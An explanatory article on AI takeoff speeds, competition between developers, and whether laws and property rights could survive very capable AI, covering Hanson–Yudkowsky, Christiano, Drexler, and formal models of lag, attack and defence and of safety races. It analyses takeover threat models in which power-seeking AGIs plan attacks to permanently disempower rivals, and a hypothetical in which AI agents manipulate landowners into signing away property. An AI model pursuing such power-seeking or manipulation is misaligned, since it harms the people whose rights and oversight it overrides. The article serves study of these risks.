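# Institutional adaptation under gradual AI progress with many competing developers

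## The claim and its terms

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), institutional adaptation means adjusting laws, organisations and property rights to increasingly capable AI systems. Some writers expect this to go tolerably well if AI capabilities grow without a sudden jump and several developers stay close enough in capability that none can dictate to the rest. Societies would then have time to write rules for one level of capability before a much higher one arrives, and nobody would be strong enough to overturn those rules. Critics doubt that these conditions will hold or that they would be enough.

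Kokotajlo (2019) gives one of the clearest short statements of the view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, although he disagrees with it. He paraphrases its proponents as saying, roughly, that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that a single project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. On this view, the arrival of advanced AI should resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many factions trading and stealing one another's techniques and forming coalitions against any front-runner.

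### Four premises

That paraphrase covers the technology and the balance of power but leaves out the institutions. With them included, the claim is a chain of four premises:

1. AI capability grows gradually, so that each level is in use for some time before a much higher one.
2. Several developers stay close to one another throughout.
3. Legislatures, courts, firms and other institutions use the time this gives them.
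4. The resulting rules still hold when AI systems are very capable.

A hypothetical case shows how each link can fail. Three companies in a small country sell AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on software or markets) to manage farmland. At first the agents only plan the sowing. After two years they negotiate leases, and after four they could run the whole land market. If all goes well, parliament uses those four years to pass an effective law under which only a human owner can sign away land.

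But the agents might go from planning the sowing to running the market in a month, before anyone has drafted a bill. Progress might instead be gradual, but one company takes the lead and its rivals go out of business, so parliament has to bargain with the only firm that can bring in the harvest. The companies might also stay evenly matched for the full four years while parliament holds hearings and passes nothing. Or parliament might pass the law in good time, but by then the agents are so much better than the owners at persuasion and paperwork that they get whatever signatures they want.

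The argument needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all of them are true at about 41%. Even if a premise is false, the result need not be disaster. Kokotajlo imagines that a single dominant project might decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

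### The basic terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a unipolar world, a single actor can impose its will on all others, an ability called a decisive strategic advantage. In a multipolar world, several developers, states or AI systems hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. Lag is the time a follower needs to reach a capability that the leader already has. How much a given lag matters depends on how fast the frontier moves. With a six-month lag, the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's capability if some measure of capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

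Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organisations. Expropriation means taking property from its owners without their consent or fair payment, and the fourth premise matters most to ordinary people because of this risk. If AI did most of the work, many people would live off shares, land or pension rights, and would depend on far more capable systems, or whoever ran them, to keep respecting those rights. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that such systems would respect them because they would need the same law to deal with one another.

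### Why gradual does not mean slow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth instead. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

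A "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with faster takeoffs. In a 2014 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at fifteen years. Doubling in four years would be nearly four times as fast, with growth of about 19% a year. The takeoff might be over within a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be almost unprecedented. For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product back to prehistory for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. This favours the first premise a little, but the early figures are very rough and history contains few large accelerations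 from which to generalise.

Even a takeoff that passes the test can feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the point with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. Fixing human output at 100 gives these figures:

| Years from the point where AI matches human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the following year |
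|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2% |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the four years before the one-year doubling begins, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this counts as slow. Yet two-thirds of the increase comes in the fourth year. Many countries have experienced 7% growth, but the world as a whole has never grown 20% in a year. A government that waited for the 20% year to show up in the statistics before acting would have about a year left before the doubling year started.

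Some people who expect gradual progress dislike the term "slow takeoff" too. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano himself said that slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems already matter a great deal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, measured from the present day.

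### Three speeds

A measure based on output combines how quickly AI capabilities grow with how quickly they spread. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around and beyond human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. The claim about institutions also depends on a third speed, that of rule-making.

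The arrival of human-level AI and the transformation of the world can be far apart in time. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon and a transformed world only much later. The view of AI as a normal technology, whose effects arrive at the pace of diffusion, is somewhat similar. Cotra prefers to measure the speed of change by physical technology, asking how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, centuries of progress arrive within months or less. Even the view that specialists call slow has the world becoming unrecognisable within years.

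Slow diffusion gives rule-makers time before a capability spreads throughout the economy, but it also hides from them what frontier AI can already do. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone, partly because regulation would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy. In that scenario, Christiano's four-year doubling of output never happens, and growth figures provide no warning.

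Rule-making has to keep up with the decisions that technology forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress happening within a few years. In that scenario, the problems include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy, and choices that are hard to reverse follow one another quickly. A legislature that needs four years to pass a major statute could handle one such choice in those years, perhaps two.

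### Where the idea comes from

The argument took its modern shape in a late 2008 blog debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, each invention gives other people a starting point for the next, from gears to the steam engine to the railway. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself very quickly and leave everyone behind.

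Hanson's test case was an imaginary firm, UberTool, which would secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could take over most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew of was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team had a long head start on some of the century's most important tools but lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

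For the second premise, the most useful part of the exchange is Hanson's list of what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor and the others. Unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Leaks, shared standards, antitrust law and mutual dependence between firms narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Their central disagreement is about recursivity. Hanson did not see why AI projects should have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers, while Yudkowsky put most weight on that advantage.

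Bostrom's position in his book was closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that a single project would probably win unless there was extensive collaboration beforehand. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that such a project would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, and that Bostrom had given no reason to expect this. Using better software to build still better software helps one project dominate only if this feedback is much stronger inside the project than outside.

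Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual progress after 2018. His core argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this step in detail in a written exchange. Yudkowsky granted that precursors always exist but denied that their effects must be proportionate. His example was chimpanzees, which have nearly all of the human brain's design but have built no nuclear plants. Christiano answered that developers select for usefulness, whereas evolution did not. Yudkowsky thought this was beside the point, because a few genetic changes had produced a huge gain in generality, and a small change in an AI design might do the same.

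Yudkowsky also attacked the third premise. Christiano had written that very powerful AI would arrive in a world already full of upheaval, with people presumably alarmed. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, a visible, gradual threat that had not produced the response an outside analyst would call obvious. It came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

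*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest picture from this period of a world with many powerful AI systems. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. In his account, many research groups automate AI research piece by piece, and each system exists alongside others of similar ability. Drexler separates "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", which by definition only one actor can have because they mean outclassing everyone else. Very capable AI guarantees supercapabilities, but it may or may not give anyone superpowers.

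On the fourth premise, Drexler argues that a world could live alongside AI systems that did not share human values if it had first used highly capable AI to rehearse attacks and had put strong defences and surveillance in place. He calls this a sketch and leaves open how the powers of the time would agree to it. He also does not take plurality for granted, since steep acceleration driven by proprietary tools could open wide gaps between groups. In *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a retrospective written four years later, Drexler judged that the abstract model still fitted well, though language models had taken the technology in a direction he had not foreseen.

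### A gradual start and a single winner

Drexler's worry about acceleration points to a gap between the first premise and the second. Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, classifies takeoffs by what happens before and after AI systems begin doing most AI research. In a fast or discontinuous takeoff, AI has little effect before that point and improves explosively afterwards. In a slow or continuous takeoff, AI also improves explosively afterwards, but earlier systems have already changed the economy. In what Larsen calls perennial slowness, AI doesn't improve explosively even after that point, perhaps because computing power limits progress.

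Larsen thinks that if multipolarity lasts, it will mostly be because of perennial slowness. A continuous takeoff begins with several developers close together, but once AI does the research, a developer with a small edge in research ability gets better AI researchers, which widen its lead. Larsen also thinks perennial slowness is unlikely. Running a trained model takes little compute compared with training it, so a developer can run huge numbers of copies, and their skills differ enough from people's that they should find easy improvements humans have missed. If Larsen is right, gradual progress gives institutions some years to prepare, but one developer still wins in the end.

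Kokotajlo's 2019 essay reached a similar conclusion from military history. Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years might give a similar advantage. The leader can stay ahead of each rival without out-inventing all of them combined, because it uses all public discoveries and keeps its own secret. Kokotajlo put the chance of some project gaining a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

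He later found a serious mistake in the argument. A leader can gain more secret ideas over its followers while its lead in months shrinks, because when everyone moves ten times faster, it takes ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead. If most of the ideas behind the leader's progress are public, followers catch up in calendar time. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since a company responsible for, say, 30% of the important research might still pull far ahead of the others. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of their progress developers manage to keep secret.

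### What can count as evidence

Nobody can observe the later part of a takeoff in advance, and the available kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions and which assumption the result depends on, as in the dispute over public and private ideas, but they cannot show that the assumption is true. Measurements of AI progress and of the lag between developers bear directly on the first two premises, but they only cover the period up to the present, while Larsen and the gradualists disagree about a change that might come later, when AI does most of the research.

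Past technologies give some idea of how long institutions usually take to adapt, provided AI resembles them. The record of AI rule-making since 2023 concerns AI itself, but lawmakers have so far dealt with systems much less capable than the ones the claim is about. The 2026 attempt by rival companies to slow down together is a single case, though a valuable one, because it tested whether close competitors would give up speed. Surveys record what informed people believe, but those people have mostly read the same arguments.

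The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Experiments and role-playing games can show how current models and human players behave when breaking a rule would benefit them, but only on a small scale and with little at stake. For now, claims about whether courts and property rights would survive among systems far more capable than the people enforcing them rest almost entirely on argument.

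## Models of competition between developers

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued informally about whether a front-runner could defeat everyone else. In a draft paper on how many superintelligences are likely to shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduced the question to a comparison of a few durations. Their result casts doubt on the expectation that gradual progress will keep several developers in contention.

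### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The actors in the model are AI systems, not companies. Each is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here a general-purpose AI that plans strategically and seeks power. The first to arrive would gain by making sure nobody can stop it, so it prepares to attack its rival. The second expects this and prepares a defence. An attack permanently disempowers the rival if it has no defence ready, and fails if it does.

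The model uses four durations:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment an AGI exists until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. This is narrower than the usual sense of takeoff, since an AGI can reach that point before it is superintelligent.
- **Lag time (LT)** is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
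- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs after takeoff to put a defence in place.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack at TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to AT < LT + DT.

The follower has to make up for its late start. If an attack takes ten days and a defence takes eight, a follower three days behind still loses, because its defence is ready on day 11, one day after the attack is complete.

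The leader wins if defence takes longer than attack, even with no lag, or if the lag is longer than the attack time, even if defence takes no time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days. With the probabilities they assign to this person, there is a 92% chance that at least one of these conditions holds, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%.

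To calculate exact probabilities, they give each duration a normal distribution and work through two cases. Durations are in days here, though the choice of unit doesn't matter. The leader wins when the margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Margin | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | about 1 |
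| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | about 0.003 |

The mean margin in the top row is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57. Variances add, so its standard deviation is the square root of 9 + 1 + 1, or about 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the leader practically always wins. In the bottom row, the mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and the standard deviation is the square root of 9 + 9 + 1, or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. This happens about three times in a thousand.

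The second figure, 0.003 (0.3%), is sensitive to the assumed lag. With everything else unchanged, the leader's chance is 5% with a lag of 20 days, 50% with 27 days and 95% with 34 days. The figure also depends on knowing each duration to within a few days. If the standard deviations were five times as large, it would be 29%.

### Why takeoff time cancels

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels out. Both systems go through takeoff and neither can attack or defend until it is over, so a longer takeoff delays them equally. If the other three durations are the same, the same system wins whether takeoff lasts one month or ten years. In this model, slow progress alone does not keep multiple developers in the field.

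The pace of progress could still matter by changing the other durations. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, a long time may pass between the first system's jump and the second's. Smooth progress should therefore shorten the lag, but slow progress may lengthen it. Suppose a follower is always behind by a tenth of the takeoff's length, an attack takes three months and a defence takes one. The follower survives a one-year takeoff, where the lag is about five weeks, but loses in a ten-year takeoff, where the lag is a year. Kokotajlo's correction of his own essay relied on the same arithmetic.

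A long takeoff also gives people time to prepare. The paper proposes, among other things, that developers find and fix weaknesses in their systems in advance, which would shorten defence time. Gradual progress would then help keep many developers in competition, but only if people used the time, so the argument's second premise would depend partly on its third.

Bostrom thought that the shape of a takeoff matters directly. He imagined a project with a six-month lead in a takeoff lasting a year. An AI takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the nine-month point, and Bostrom concluded that the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, this difference in ability has no effect, because a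 finished defence stops any attacker, however superior.

That is the weakest assumption behind the cancellation, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff could matter again without it. Economists who study conflict often model the chance of victory as depending on relative strength, for example by setting the leader's chance equal to its share of the two sides' combined strength. If capability is treated as strength, a leader six months ahead has a 59% chance of winning when capability doubles every year and a 98% chance when it doubles every month. In this model, slow progress does protect followers, as the gradualists expected.

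### Offence and defence

The offence-defence balance is how costly or slow a successful attack is compared with a successful defence. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, it is the relation between AT and DT. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the balance to favour attackers. Their evidence comes mostly from cybersecurity research, where small investments seem to help the attacker and very large ones may help the defender.

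Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in. If each side finds one flaw at random, the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found only 1% of the time. If each side finds 99, the attacker still gets in 99% of the time, since it has only a 1% chance of missing the one flaw the defender left open. The defender is safe only after finding all 100. Very capable AI might make such a complete search possible, which would be a large change in the defender's favour.

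In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national security policy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in two important areas. A cure for an engineered pathogen takes much longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread. Power grids and water systems run old software that their operators may leave unpatched for years, sometimes because the maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, withstands attacks better. They conclude that governments should let technology that favours defence spread widely and restrict technology that favours catastrophic attacks, so the right number of people with access to a powerful AI depends on what that AI can do.

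Slowing attack and defence by the same proportion can protect the follower, even though their ratio stays the same. If an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, the leader wins, because the defence would not be ready until 101. If both systems have fewer resources and everything after takeoff takes 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence 75. The lag is still 51, so the defence is ready at 126 and the follower survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that limiting the resources available to AGIs would favour a multipolar outcome. Slowing takeoff itself does not help the follower in this way.

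### When the systems can choose

The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax four of them with further models: the leader can only attack and the follower can only defend, each acts as soon as it can, each knows who is ahead, and there are only two players. They discuss the other four more briefly: a finished defence always works, there is only one round, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, and the two sides cannot bargain.

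Suppose first that the leader attacks only if the expected value of attacking exceeds the value of leaving its rival alone. If victory is worth 100, peace 60 and a failed attack 50, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20%. If a failed attack is worth 0, perhaps because other AGIs would retaliate or stop trading with the attacker, the chance must be above 60%. The paper ranks victory far above peace and peace only slightly above failure, so it predicts that leaders will usually attack. Making failure worse for the attacker is one of the interventions in which the paper's authors have most confidence.

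Letting either side attack or defend changes little. The follower could now strike first, but its attack succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, which is hard to satisfy. Preparing to attack also leaves the follower open to the leader's attack.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a bigger difference. A system that estimates the gap at six months but gives itself only a 50% chance of being the leader sees less chance of winning by attacking and more danger of being attacked, so defending becomes more attractive. Additional rivals also favor defending, because a system that wants to be the sole winner has to beat every one of them. A leader with an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of beating them all. Rivals built on different designs are even harder to defeat, since each needs its own plan of attack.

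Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would prevent a fight between the leader and the follower, even though fighting would harm both. They take their reasons from the political scientist James Fearon. Each side has private information that it gains by misrepresenting, and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. The leader would still gain from attacking tomorrow even if the follower handed over resources today. If trade between them were valuable enough, the leader might keep its word, which would favour a multipolar outcome.

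### Are several powerful AIs safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that one dominant AI would probably be less safe for people than several. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may be able to gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. With twenty independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%.

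This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Developers copy one another's methods, so a flaw in the standard way of training an AI could affect every system at once, and twenty systems with the same flaw are no safer than one. The argument also depends on there being enough aligned systems to make a difference, and one among twenty may not be enough to protect anyone.

The main risk on the other side, which the paper acknowledges, is lasting conflict. Several superintelligences might fight long, destructive and inconclusive wars in which people were the civilian casualties, even if many of the AIs were aligned. If such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI could be the better choice. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge that several are safer on balance, but they call this tentative and do not estimate how likely lasting conflict is. (Whether AI systems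 would have reasons of their own to respect people's property is a separate question, which depends on games between people and AI systems.)

### The race model

The Lag-Attack-Defence model begins when powerful AIs already exist. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competition to build the first one. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

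A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

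Extra teams are dangerous because each team expects to win less often as the number of teams grows, so it expects to lose less from its own carelessness. The benefit of moving ahead of a rival does not shrink in the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 they give these risks of disaster:

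| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When μ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little, so the risks are much lower. Less enmity also lowers the risk. For five ignorant teams with μ = 2, the risk is 60% at *e* = 1 and 20% at *e* = 0.5.

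Knowledge of capabilities usually raises the risk. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing about capabilities has no particular reason to do so. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability and enmity both matter little. More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (large μ), as the fall from 1.3% to 0.5% shows. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

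### More developers: better or worse?

In one model, extra developers shorten the lag and give a would-be conqueror more rivals to defeat, which favours a multipolar outcome. In the other, they usually make the first powerful AI less safe. These results are compatible because the first model covers what happens after powerful AI exists, while the second covers the race to build it. But the race comes first, and a disaster during it would rule out a multipolar outcome.

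The added risk of disaster from racing can outweigh the benefit of having more teams. Suppose, for illustration, that going from two teams to five raises the chance of a lasting multipolar outcome, given no disaster, from 50% to 80%. With μ = 2 and public knowledge, the overall chance of avoiding disaster and staying multipolar still falls from 29% to 26%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that more AGI projects may not make people safer overall, because a larger number would be harder to restrain, monitor or shut down.

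Newer economic work supports the worry that adding competitors speeds up a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger of a catastrophe. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm that its speed adds, so each has more reason to hurry when there are more of them. In the main illustration, three racing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If one laboratory slows down alone, the benefit is much smaller, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

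Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 4% also depends on safety research producing steady benefits over time. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about the real danger. The direction of the effect is better supported, because it follows from each laboratory bearing only part of the harm it causes.

Gan also finds a case in which the two models agree. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, sharing would bring the lag close to zero without adding any racers. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave some findings out. Publishing would also put dangerous capabilities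 in the hands of anyone able to use them, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent where attackers have the advantage.

### What rivals should know about each other

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. The danger in this model increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. When rivals can keep observing each other and adjusting, more information often reduces the danger.

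*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing can last if the danger is low, and only pacing can last if it is high. Under pacing, the leader stops until safety research or its rival catches up, and firms that are level advance in step with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Close competitors can therefore restrain each other without a regulator if the danger to their own profits is large enough. Hidden progress makes this harder because a firm that can build a larger lead before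 its rival notices has more to gain from racing ahead.

An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology. If each finds out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. Even in this model, transparency can backfire when firms only partly trust each other to act rationally, because somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become faster still before stopping immediately is worthwhile again.

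States face the same problem but trust each other less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research, make cooperation on it harder, and encourage secrecy. Secrecy is especially harmful if each side's restraint depends on seeing what the other is doing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

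Hendrycks and colleagues think states can restrain each other without trust, through deterrence by sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state racing towards superintelligence could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dictate to everyone else. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish, and because every state knows this, none makes a serious attempt to build superintelligence.

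The threats form a ladder:

1. Spying on the project.
2. Covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders or corrupting training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, or threats against things unconnected with AI.

Takeoff time matters again under this scheme because a saboteur acts during takeoff. It cancels from the Lag-Attack-Defence inequality, which assumes that nobody can act then. The threatened state has to notice the project, decide what to do and disrupt it before the leader can use what it has built. If that takes four months, it can be done during a two-year takeoff but not a three-week one. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a fast takeoff because even a tenfold speed-up from fully automated AI research would compress a decade of development into a year. Gradual progress makes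 the threat of sabotage more credible, but it offers no obvious moment to carry it out.

Military escalation is the most direct objection. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated both problems. They want states to build data centres far from cities and to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also argue that hardening a huge data centre by burying it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and leave it open to insiders and hackers, and that a rival could attack it during construction.

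The answer on hardening holds as long as advanced AI needs enormous, visible data centres. If developers learn to do the same work with much less computing power, there will be no single large target, and an attacker may not know where to look. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI inspectors could eventually check what a site is doing without revealing its secrets, but they call the idea speculative.

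Another difficulty is knowing whom to punish and for what. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller notes that it is obvious who launched a missile strike but may not be obvious who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination, and that it is hard to deter an attack by threatening retaliation if nobody knows who the attacker is. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military systems recognisable.

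Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. This seems harder than nuclear deterrence, which mostly discourages the use of a weapon, because the scheme has to discourage building a system that may look much like a profitable product. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for verification and eventually a more cooperative path to advanced AI, and they don't expect it to last for decades.

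### Can a shifting balance of power last?

Some people who expect superintelligence soon think that no standoff of this kind can last long without a binding agreement. If AI makes power shift very quickly between states, sooner or later one of them will be able to disable the others' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with little loss to itself. It would be strange for that state to wait until a rival had the same chance. On this view, the unstable period has to end in domination by one state, a settlement that keeps several states at similar strength, or a catastrophe. States that expect to fall behind would also have reason to strike before they lose the ability.

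The nuclear age provides some evidence on both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the rivals settled into deterrence. But two cases of restraint are weak evidence, especially if rivals expected a lead in AI to bring a greater advantage than a few years of nuclear monopoly did.

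Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the premise that AI could disarm a nuclear power. Destroying every warhead at once is very complex, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. A defender can also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons keep the world multipolar among the states that have them, even if their AI capabilities are very unequal, but they don't keep companies evenly matched.

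Beliefs can cause a war even if Fearon is right. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they think a rival's AI can do, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike might provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the problem, because it rewards cutting corners on safety. Kreps's argument is a real difficulty for the gradualist view, because the slow progress that gives institutions more time to adapt also gives rivals more time to misjudge one another.

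### Conditions for stability

Together, the models suggest five conditions under which several powerful developers could coexist. Slower progress helps meet some of these conditions much more than others.

- **Followers can defend themselves in time.** For every follower, lag plus defence time must be shorter than the leader's attack time. Slower progress helps if people use it to build defences, and may hurt if it stretches the lag.
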